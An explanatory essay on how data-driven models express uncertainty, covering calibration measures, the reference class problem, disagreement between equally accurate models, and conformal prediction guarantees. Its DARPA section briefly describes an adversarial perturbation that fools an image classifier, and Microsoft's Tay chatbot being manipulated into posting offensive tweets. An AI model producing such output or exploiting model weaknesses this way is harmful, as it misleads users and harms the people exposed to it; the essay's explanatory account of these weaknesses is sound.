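# How data-driven models represent uncertainty and how their biases can be exploited

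## What is a data-driven model, and what was held against it?

A data-driven model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a person. Spam filters, programs that forecast rain or read X-rays, and language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are all data-driven models. The older approach is to write the rules by hand, as when tax lawyers turn the tax code into rules that a program such as TurboTax applies. Nobody has managed to write rules that distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of rabbits, so engineers collect labelled photographs and use a fitting procedure to find the difference.

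Data-driven models are usually right but sometimes wrong. Most of them attach a probability or confidence score to each answer, which should indicate how far a user can rely on it. Anyone relying on these answers needs to know how accurate the scores are and how other people could exploit the remaining errors.

### Fitting a model to examples

A data-driven model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image model takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and produces a score for each possible answer. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. Defense Media Network describes how a network that names pets is trained. A training algorithm compares the network's answer with the photograph's label, then works backward through the network, making small changes to the weights that bring the answer closer to the label. After enough rounds with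 different photographs, the network can also name dogs, cats and rabbits in photographs that were not in the training set, which is the goal of training.

The model then turns its scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores for cat, dog and rabbit are 2, 1 and 0. The usual method raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, so that every number is positive, and then divides each by the total. This gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit. A language model does the same for tens of thousands of possible next words or pieces of words.

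This arithmetic would produce three positive numbers that add up to one whatever the scores were, so it doesn't show that 0.67 is accurate. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) describes every probability as the output of a prediction method, in which somebody chooses which facts about the situation to record and a function turns those facts into a number. Somebody then has to check whether answers assigned 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

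The fitting procedure works to reduce an average. For a classifier the usual quantity is the log loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where *n* is the number of examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the true label of example *i*. A probability of 0.9 on the true label costs 0.105, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Developers minimise the average because they want good results on future cases, and the average over a large sample is the natural estimate of how the model will do on more cases of the same sort.

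This improves the stated probabilities. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases but cannot tell the cases apart, so it must give them all the same probability *q* of being right. Its average loss is $-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at *q* = 0.9, the true frequency. This is why models that minimise log loss tend to have trustworthy probabilities on average. *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) reports this tendency, but also reports that the designs used in modern neural networks can produce poor probabilities.

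Minimizing the average loss can also make a model worse on rare cases. A kind of case that makes up 1% of the examples accounts for only 1% of the terms in the average. If a change to the model's weights adds 0.5 to the loss on those cases and takes 0.01 off the loss on all the others, the average falls by about 0.005, so the training procedure will make the change.

### The DARPA account

In 2017 John Launchbury criticized data-driven models in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Technica Curiosa. He directed the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He divided artificial intelligence into three waves: handcrafted rules, statistical learning (the data-driven models), and a hoped-for third wave of systems that would build explanatory models of the world. He gave the second wave plenty of credit. No vehicle finished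 DARPA's desert race for self-driving cars in 2004, and five finished a year later, once the teams had turned to machine learning. But he also made three criticisms of the second wave.

He called these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". His evidence was a photograph that a captioning program had described as "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which he remarked no human being would ever say. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Arati Prabhakar from her time as DARPA's director, uses the same caption and credits it to the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei. One bad caption is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how often the program fails. The phrase "individually unreliable" also has two possible meanings. It could mean only that the model makes mistakes, which is true of every human expert. It could also mean that nothing in the output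 shows which answers are wrong. That is a serious complaint, because a user who is told that a system is right nine times in ten still can't tell whether to trust a particular answer. The strangeness of the caption gives some support to this second meaning, since people have a fair sense of where other people go wrong, but that sense is of little use against errors no person would make.

The next criticism was that others can exploit the flaws. A vision system correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. An engineer then added a faint pattern, worked out from the system's own calculations, and the system labelled the result a gibbon with 99% certainty, although the two pictures looked the same to a human. The high confidence is as troubling as the wrong label, because a user who relied on it to catch the error would have had no warning.

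Launchbury's last criticism was that "skewed training data creates maladaptation", and his example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a young American and could learn from the people who talked to it. Users sent it large amounts of offensive material, it began to post offensive material of its own, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

Tay is weaker evidence for the charge about training data than Launchbury suggested. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users reportedly got some of the worst tweets by asking the bot to repeat what they had written. Repeating a sentence on request doesn't involve learning from it. Other replies did seem to be the bot's own. Microsoft said that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability", but did not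 disclose the vulnerability. The episode therefore supports the charge of exploitation at least as well as the charge about training data, and nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of the bot's behavior came from each cause. To establish the effect of training data, researchers have to change the data deliberately and measure what the model does afterwards.

Launchbury's claim that second-wave systems had "minimal capability to reason", which Prabhakar's slides also made in nearly the same words, no longer holds either. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced new results by its models in mathematics, computer science and physics, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*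 (2026) reported that the models finished the proof, which covers every dimension, on 18 October, and that a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, followed the next day. A month later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the Lean proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians then ran it through several proof-checkers.

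These are still data-driven models. Launchbury returned to his scheme some years later to make sense of ChatGPT and similar models, according to Galois' *John Launchbury*. Although the claim about reasoning failed, the three charges still seem to apply. The ability to reason affects how hard a problem a model can solve, while the charges concern whether a given answer is right and whether somebody has tampered with it. In both mathematical cases, the assurance came from a checker outside the model that went through the argument line by line. Somebody who asks about a rash or a contract has no such checker. DARPA continued to make the complaint about reliability. In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, the agency's Peter Highnam, speaking about its later AI Next programme, said that second-wave systems still lacked robust underpinnings.

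### Measuring "impressive" and "unreliable"

An invented example shows that Launchbury's phrase is not a paradox. In it, a model answers 1,000 questions, 900 of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind, and attaches 90% confidence to every answer.

| Kind of case | Cases | Right answers implied by 90% confidence | Right answers in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 810 | 880 |
| Rare | 100 | 90 | 20 |
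| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, which here is 90%. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. This model is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 cases as a whole, because it gets 70 more common cases right than its confidence implies and 70 fewer rare ones. On rare cases it is right only one time in five, though it still gives those answers with 90% confidence.

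The model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by its confidence, because it gives every answer the same confidence. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model that predicts the overall frequency for every observation has good calibration and zero discrimination. Calibration, in Höltgen's words, "tells you how many events will occur, without telling you which ones". That may be all an insurer with a thousand policies needs, but a patient needs to know whether their own diagnosis is right.

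The Brier score takes in both properties at once. For answers that are either right or wrong it is

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where *N* is the number of answers, $p_i$ is now the stated confidence in answer *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect. In the example 900 right answers contribute 0.01 each and 100 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, and the average is 0.09. The score is "strictly proper", which means that stating the true probability, and no other number, gives the best score in expectation, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggeration or by false modesty. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out how such a score splits into three parts: miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the outcomes and their overall frequency. For the model above the parts are 0, 0 and 0.09.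 Now imagine a second model that gives the same 1,000 answers but attaches about 98% confidence to the common cases and 20% to the rare ones. Its accuracy is still 90% and its calibration is still perfect. Its discrimination term, however, is 0.054, and its Brier score falls to 0.036. The answers are no better than before, but a user can now tell which of them to throw away.

Research on machine learning more often reports the expected calibration error, or ECE. As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines it, the analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

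$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

with $n_m$ of the *n* answers in bin *m*. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers to read the E as "estimated", because the figure always comes from a finite sample. In the running example all the answers fall into one bin, the gap in that bin is zero, and so the ECE is zero. Sort the same answers by kind of case instead, and the gaps are about 8 points for the common ones and 70 for the rare ones, a weighted average of 14 points. The error was there all along, and sorting by confidence hid it.

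Minimizing calibration error alone can make a classifier less accurate. Gupta and Ramdas had reported that one way of correcting the probabilities of image classifiers gave the best results on their calibration measure. The method handles each class separately, replaces every stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin, and skips the usual last step of making the probabilities add up to one. Resin repeated the comparison using the Brier score and its parts, averaged over seven classifiers. On a set of photographs in ten classes, the method cut miscalibration to a seventh but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%. With a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A gentler correction, which passes the probabilities through a smoothed curve that never slopes downward, reduced miscalibration only modestly but barely lowered accuracy, so ranking the two by calibration error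 alone would wrongly favor the first.

### Two senses of bias

Bias usually means systematic error, where outputs repeatedly depart from the truth in the same direction. It is always relative to a set of cases, so errors that cancel in an average may still be systematic within a smaller group. The model in the example has no bias over the full 1,000 cases, since its stated confidence is 90% and it is right on 90% of them. On the rare cases its confidence is always 70 points too high, and anyone who can restrict its inputs to those cases can make it wrong four times in five.

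Bias can also mean a learned preference for a feature that shouldn't decide the answer. Suppose a model learns to mark school essays from a collection in which the better essays were also longer. Length helps predict the mark, so using it lowers the average loss, and the fitting procedure cannot distinguish features that make an essay good from those that merely occur in good essays. As long as length and quality go together, the marks are right on average, and accuracy, Brier score and ECE may all look excellent. But a pupil who discovers the preference can then pad an essay to get a higher mark.

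The two senses need different remedies. Once somebody has measured a constant overstatement on a known kind of case, they can subtract it. A preference for length does not show up in any average over essays like those in the collection, so an examiner needs long bad essays and short good ones to find it.

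## What does a probability about a single case mean?

The checks described so far all need many answers. If a model gives a patient a 12% chance of dying within a year, she will either die or survive, and nobody can rerun the year to count how often she dies. The figure has to come from what happened to other people, and somebody has to decide which people to include.

### One person, many groups

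The obvious way to assign a patient a probability of death is to use the death rate among similar people. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, wrote in 1949 that any person or event belongs to many such groups, and that different groups give different probabilities. The group chosen is called the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it is called the reference class problem.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend and only ten pay. Ten of those attending are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. (These figures imply that Alfred paid, because nine scouts and two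 Canadians can add up to at most ten payers only if he is counted twice. With twenty payers, the puzzle works as intended.) The problem arises because neither the scouts nor the Canadians are a subset of the other group, so one can't simply prefer the narrower group.

The choice of comparison group can matter a great deal in court. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, describe the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at New York's Kennedy airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. This was possibly one of eight smuggling trips, and the sentencing rules required an estimate of the total quantity he had carried. The government's statistician used data on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. Shonubi was Nigerian, but he also lived in New Jersey and worked as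 a toll booth operator. Data on smugglers from New Jersey, or on smugglers caught anywhere, could have given a different total.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. Those who treat it as a degree of belief have to start from some opinion before they see any data, and a similar ambiguity arises in choosing that opinion. Hájek's answer was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, one should ask for the chance that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is, say, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, rather than for an unconditional chance.

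We still have to choose which facts to put after "given that". The group of people who match the patient shrinks quickly as we add facts, so using everything known about her, though it seems natural, can leave too few records for a reliable estimate. If we start with a million medical records and each yes-or-no attribute halves those that remain, ten attributes leave about 1,000, enough to estimate a death rate of 10% with a typical sampling error of one percentage point. Fifteen leave about 30, with a typical error of over five points, and twenty leave about one, which may well be the patient's own.

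Li and Meng (2020), in *A Multi-resolution Theory for Approximating Infinite-p-Zero-n*, give a general account of this trade-off. A person has endlessly many attributes, so the number of other people who match on all of them is zero. A prediction must therefore stop at some number of attributes, *R*, and its expected error has three parts:

$$\text{error}(R) = \tau^2 + A(R) + \varepsilon(R,n)$$

The term τ² is the error that would remain with every attribute and unlimited data. *A(R)* is the error added by ignoring all the attributes after the first *R*, and it shrinks as *R* grows. The last term is the error from estimating with a training sample of *n* cases, which usually grows with *R*. Using more attributes therefore bases the estimate on people more like the patient, but usually makes it less precise.

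A model that uses hundreds of attributes makes the same tradeoff. It learns which attributes matter and pools people who differ only in the rest. Roth and Tolbert describe training as finding the groupings automatically, which doesn't avoid the problem.

### From groups to individuals, and back

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) distinguishes two ways of connecting a person's risk with frequencies. One goes from group to individual. To estimate the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months, an analyst picks some attributes, such as age, sex and smoking, finds people who match Sam on them, and uses their death rate as his risk. Dawid has no doubt that this is useful, but it gives Sam's own risk only if the analyst has no reason to distinguish him from the others in the group. Usually the analyst knows too much about Sam for that.

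More data doesn't remove the choice of reference group. Suppose a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. An analyst could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate on all his other exams, or from the failure rate of all the other students on this exam. The two rates would usually differ, however many cases each was based on. Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency settles at a stable value, which he calls a "deep" risk, as the analyst adds attributes. Such evidence would be hard to get, because the matching group shrinks until only the individual in question is left. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the table and the air might push the probability of heads to 0 or 1.

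In the individual-to-group approach, a forecaster assigns a probability to each case by any method, and group frequencies are then used to test those probabilities. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. The forecasts are calibrated overall because it rains on half the days, but they are not calibrated on the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. Dawid's strictest test requires calibration on every group of days that someone could pick out using the information the forecaster had. He proved that if two forecasters with the same information both pass, the difference between their probabilities for the same day must shrink towards zero over time, so group frequencies seem to determine individual risks.

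They do so only in the limit of an endless series. A forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of cases, including Sam's, and still pass. The proof doesn't show how to make such forecasts, and no method can guarantee them however the weather turns out. The probabilities also depend on the information used. A forecaster who also measures wind speed would give different probabilities, scattered around those of a forecaster who doesn't. Dawid himself states the odds at which he would bet and lets others check his record. In a footnote, he refuses to have his forecasts judged as estimates of objective individual risks, since "there are no such things!"

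### What outcomes cannot settle

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that no record of outcomes could reveal individual risks. In one imagined world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God tossed a fair coin for each day before the start of time and fixed the weather accordingly, so each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 100%. In both worlds, any particular pattern of wet and dry over ten days has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Patterns of any other length also have the same probability in both worlds, so no test on the weather records can distinguish the two.

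We can still use records to compare forecasters. A forecaster who says 50% every day gets a Brier score of 0.25. If a rival reliably gets a better score of 0.10 on new days, the first forecaster has to stop believing that each day's chance was 50%. If no rival appears, the weather may be random, or nobody may have found what determines it. Li and Meng reach a similar conclusion from their formula, in which what looks like random variation among people who match on *R* attributes is the accumulated effect of the other attributes, plus a remainder that nobody could show from data to be different from zero.

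### The dispute over one offender

Forensic psychologists have argued about what a probability of violence means for an individual defendant. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed that statistical predictions of violence are too imprecise to be useful for individuals. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories by score. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2014) sets out the data and the argument. Of 608 violent offenders, 192 committed another violent act, and the share who did so rose from 0% in the lowest category to 100% in the highest. For the fifth category, Hart, Michie and Cooke gave a 95% interval of 27 to 44% for the group's risk and 3 to 91% for the risk of an individual in it. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" at the individual level.

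Imrey and Dawid call this reasoning seriously mistaken, and point out that it would count equally against statistical prediction in medicine, insurance and lending. A confidence interval uses a sample to set bounds on some feature of a population, such as a rate. Hart and his co-authors got their interval for individuals by putting different quantities into a 1927 formula for estimating a proportion. Entering a rate of 35% and a sample size of one reproduces their range. But the rate in a sample of one person can only be 0 or 100%. The calculation also doesn't use the number of other offenders in the category, so the interval would be just as wide if a million offenders had been studied.

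Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics, but part of the objection still holds. By their definition, the risk of a group is the average of its members' individual risks. A category with a rate of 35% might consist of people who each have a 35% risk, or of 35 people in every hundred who are certain to reoffend and 65 who are certain not to. As with the rain, the outcomes would look the same. A parole board that decides hundreds of cases has good reason to use the rates, but it can't tell a particular prisoner that 35% is a fact about him. Imrey and Dawid take no position on how courts should use these instruments.

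### Equally good models, different answers

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) collects medical evidence that good models often disagree about a patient's risk, although one would expect them to converge if individual risks were there to be found. In the clearest study, Lemeshow, Klar and Teres applied two models that predict death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models were about equally good in calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But their predictions for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in 19.8%.

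Stern shows how this can happen with six patients, three of whom will die. A method puts two of those three in a high-risk group with one patient who will live, and puts the remaining three patients in a low-risk group. The death rate is then two in three in the high-risk group and one in three in the low-risk group. There are nine ways to form such groups, all with the same calibration and discrimination, and no patient is in the same group in all nine.

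The two intensive-care models used 12 and 13 risk factors, and only three were common to both. The chance of death given one set of facts can properly differ from the chance given another, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But the doctor still has to act on one of them. Chang and colleagues describe a comparison of three accepted heart-disease risk scores that doctors use to decide who should take aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

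Models with the same inputs and training data can also disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this predictive multiplicity and illustrates it with 100 people, each of whom has or lacks each of two features. The models are simple rules that add up the weights of the features a person has and compare the total with a threshold. Four different rules classify 75 people correctly, and no rule of this kind does better.

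| Features present | People | True outcome | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Second only | 25 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First only | 25 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both | 25 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Marx and colleagues use two measures to compare the best model with its competitors, meaning models whose error rate is at most a chosen margin higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competitor. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

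They then measured both on records that the news organization ProPublica had gathered about COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted its predictions for over 17% of the people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. Accuracy limits this disagreement. Two yes-or-no models can differ about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share on which they differ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The two rules in the table each have a 25% error rate and differ on 50% of cases, the most possible.

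Comparing models only by their yes-or-no predictions misses some of their disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make all the same yes-or-no predictions, even though one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues argue that widespread disagreement of this kind need not persist, because it can be used to find where a model is wrong. The owners of two models first choose the largest gap ε they will tolerate between two predictions, and the share α of the population on which they will accept larger gaps. They also need data that neither model was trained on. The procedure then runs as follows.

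1. Find everyone whose two predictions differ by more than ε. If these people make up less than α of the population, stop.
2. Divide them into those to whom model 1 gives the higher probability and those to whom model 2 does. At least one of these groups contains α/2 of the population or more.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the observed frequency. The two averages are more than ε apart, so at least one of them misses the frequency by more than ε/2.
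4. Pick the model and group with the largest error, measured as the squared miss times the group's share of the population. Shift all of that model's predictions in the group by the amount of the miss, so that their average becomes correct.
5. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the models predict whether patients will return to hospital. In a group that makes up a tenth of all patients, model 1's predictions average 30% and model 2's average 50%, and 45% of the group returns. Model 1's average is 15 points too low, so its owner adds 15 points to each of its predictions for the group. This lowers its Brier score by 0.10 × 0.15², or 0.00225.

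In general a correction of size Δ in a group with share μ lowers the score by μΔ². By steps 2 and 3, the largest such error is at least α/2 × (ε/2)², which is αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round the corrections, which reduces the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so if the models start with scores $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of rounds *T* has a limit:

$$T \le (B_1 + B_2)\,\frac{16}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}$$

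The procedure must therefore end, and it can end only at step 1, with the models in near agreement about nearly everyone.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that getting two models to agree within five points on 95% of people takes 800 rounds and about 34,000 cases, if the models' Brier scores start at 0.1 or less. Those figures leave out constant factors. The formula above gives a worst case of 25,600 rounds, which is still not much for a computer. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many attributes the models use. The procedure only measures frequencies in large groups, whereas matching people on every attribute would leave groups of one.

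This is consistent with the findings about COMPAS, because Marx and colleagues compared models of one fixed type, and a corrected model need not belong to that type. The table shows how the correction works and where it stops. If we treat the answers of rules A and B as probabilities of 1 and 0, they differ on 50 people, those with the first feature only and those with both. Rule A gives all 50 a probability of 1, rule B gives them 0, and half of them have the outcome. After two corrections, both models assign 50% to all 50 people, so they agree completely, and both Brier scores have fallen from 0.25 to 0.125. Yet the agreed probability is wrong for all 50, because the features determine the outcome exactly. Everyone with only the first feature has the outcome, and nobody with both features does. If somebody then adds rule C, the procedure removes half of the remaining error and stops again.

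Roth and colleagues say they guarantee only that the models will agree, not that their predictions will be true. Each correction reduces error, but the corrections stop when the available models agree. How close the resulting predictions are to the truth depends on which models people have proposed.

Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection they credit to Konstantin Genin. Suppose two reconciled models agree within one point on 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. Why should he care that the models agree about everybody else? They concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They reply that few people are in his position, so it is feasible for an institution to treat them differently, either by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favorable to the person. With more data, the institution can also make the 1% smaller.

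This is a good answer for the institution, and it gives Kasey a fairer procedure, but he still has no single answer about his risk. The promise covers 99% of the population that supplied the data. If people like Kasey are rarer in the data than in real life, the institution may face many more of them than it has planned for. The procedure also flags only people about whom the models disagree. It would not send the 50 people in the table to a panel, because both models give them the same wrong figure.

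### Probabilities as constructions

Roth and Tolbert accept that the reference class problem remains for a single prediction. Höltgen (2026) argues that it "is not actually a problem". If every probability is the output of a prediction method, an event has no true probability that we could find by choosing the right reference class. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and the user should pick one they expect to be calibrated on the sets that matter to them. On this view, Hájek's conditional probabilities are not specific enough, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis.

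Höltgen uses the decision to carry an umbrella to show how such constructed numbers are useful. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3. If the chance of rain is *p*, the expected annoyance is 1 − *p* with the umbrella and 3*p* without it, so carrying one is better whenever *p* is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated on the days above that threshold and also on the days below it, the total annoyance over those days will equal the total implied by the forecasts. This holds whether the weather is random or fixed in advance.

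The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably based on data from women with the same gene mutation. Dawid asked whether she was right to treat this figure as her own risk. Höltgen answers yes, as long as we remember that the doctors constructed the figure using a particular method, and that a different method might have given a different figure.

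This removes the question of which group is the true one, but the group must still be chosen to suit a purpose, which is little help to a woman deciding on a mastectomy. She makes the decision once, and a prediction can be calibrated on a single case only if it is 0 or 1. Höltgen admits that calibration can't be expected when somebody faces only a few grave decisions, and suggests more caution with these than with deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A method's good record still gives some reason to rely on its next prediction, if the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

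## How can a model be right on average and wrong for a whole group?

A method can be accurate across a population but inaccurate for part of it. In the example of 1,000 cases, 90% confidence was right overall but far too high for the rare cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with a doctor who gives each new patient a range for the effect of a drug, such as a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. The ranges contain the true result for 95% of patients, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for everybody older.

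For a given overall error rate, a model can be wrong about a larger share of a small group than of a large one. Suppose the ranges are wrong for 5% of all patients, and all of those patients belong to one group. If that group makes up half of the patients, the ranges are still right for 90% of its members. If it makes up a fifth, they are right for 75%, and if it makes up a twentieth, they may be right for none.

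Coverage is the share of cases in which a range contains the true answer. Write *X* for a patient's recorded features, *Y* for the outcome, *C(X)* for the range and α for the miss rate the doctor will accept. A marginal guarantee is a promise about the average over everyone who might walk in:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

A conditional guarantee makes the promise separately for each kind of patient:

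$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

Patients want the conditional guarantee. The marginal one is much easier to provide.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that put a range with a marginal guarantee around any model's output. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. Divide the data in two, and fit the model on one part.
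2. Use the model to predict the outcomes of the *n* cases in the other part, the calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

Suppose the model's errors on nine calibration patients are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 mmHg. For 80% coverage, *k* is 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 9, and a patient with a predicted fall of 12 gets a range of 3 to 21. For 90% coverage, *k* is 9, the margin is 14, and the range is −2 to 26. For 95% coverage, *k* is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method returns an infinite range.

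The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's error among the nine old ones. The new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model's large errors produce wide ranges. It does require the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but the guarantee lapses for patients who differ systematically from the earlier ones.

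The 80% probability is also an average over all the calibration samples the doctor might have drawn. A real clinic calibrates only once, so its actual coverage may fall below the target. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) cites a known bound on this risk. With $n$ calibration cases, the chance that actual coverage falls short of the target by more than $\gamma$ is at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. For a method with a 95% target and 1,000 calibration cases, the chance that coverage is below 90% is therefore less than 1%.

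The procedure above gives every patient the same margin. If the model's errors are usually around 5 mmHg but around 20 mmHg for the few patients under 25, the sorted list consists mostly of small errors, so the margin suits the older patients. The doctor's ranges can therefore miss too often for young patients even when the overall count is correct.

A marginal guarantee still limits how many people can have poor coverage. Colombo shows, with no further assumption about the population, that for any share δ, at least 1 − δ of people have coverage of 1 − α/δ or better. With 95% coverage overall, at most 10% of people can have coverage below 50%, since a larger group would by itself push the overall miss rate above 5%. But this floor on coverage drops quickly as δ shrinks, and in this example it reaches zero at δ = 5%. The bound also doesn't identify the people with poor coverage.

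The floor is higher if coverage varies little from person to person. Under Colombo's other bound, a standard deviation of 10 points means that at least 90% of people have coverage of 65% or more. Using this bound requires estimating the standard deviation, however, and his theorem for doing so assumes a known limit on the estimator's error for each person's coverage.

### Why coverage for every individual is out of reach

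Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a conditional guarantee is useless without assumptions about the population. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method that achieves the guarantee for every possible population must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every *x* that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that when the features are continuous measurements, no earlier case exactly matches the new one, so without further assumptions the data carry no information about how widely outcomes vary at that exact point.

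The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this by comparing two populations. The proof starts with a patient's exact measurements *x* and an absurd outcome, such as a fall of 1,000 mmHg. The second population is identical to the real one except that one draw in a million returns a patient with measurements *x* and this outcome. A sample of a thousand records from the second population has less than a 0.1% chance of including such a patient, so any method will behave almost identically on the two populations. But in the second population, everyone with measurements exactly *x* has this outcome. If a method guarantees 95% coverage for every individual in every population, its range at *x* must therefore include 1,000 with 95% probability in the second population, and with almost 95% probability in the real one. The same argument works for any other number,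 however large.

So a method with this guarantee does no better than one that ignores the data and gives a range covering every number 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise. The theorem also applies to every population without repeated feature values, including smooth and simple ones. A method with the guarantee has to widen its ranges everywhere because the data can't rule out the planted patient.

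Repeated feature values offer one way to avoid this problem. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) points out that if an exact *x* has positive probability, a method can calibrate using only earlier cases with that *x*. With enough such cases, the ranges can be narrow. This works for a form with three yes-or-no questions but hardly ever for a medical record.

### Covering every large group

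Perhaps individuals are too much to ask for. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker promise, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way to keep it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then miss 0.5% of patients, and even if all of those belong to a single group of 10%, the miss rate in that group is 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. (The qualification is there because a method may also return an empty range at random now and then, which changes the formula slightly.)

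This is surprising, since groups containing 10% of patients are large enough to study. The difficulty is that "every" group includes groups nobody could describe, such as one made up of exactly those patients whose outcomes will turn out to be extreme.

The proof starts with the 10% of cases, judged by features and outcome together, whose outcomes the ranges are least likely to contain. It then builds an artificial population from a huge but finite list of real cases. No two cases on the list have the same features, so features alone can identify the badly covered cases, and the guarantee must hold for them as a group. The method is given too few records to distinguish this list from the real population, so it must also cover 95% of the worst 10% in the real population. For a method that either covers a case or doesn't, all the misses fall within that 10%, so the overall miss rate can be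 at most 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

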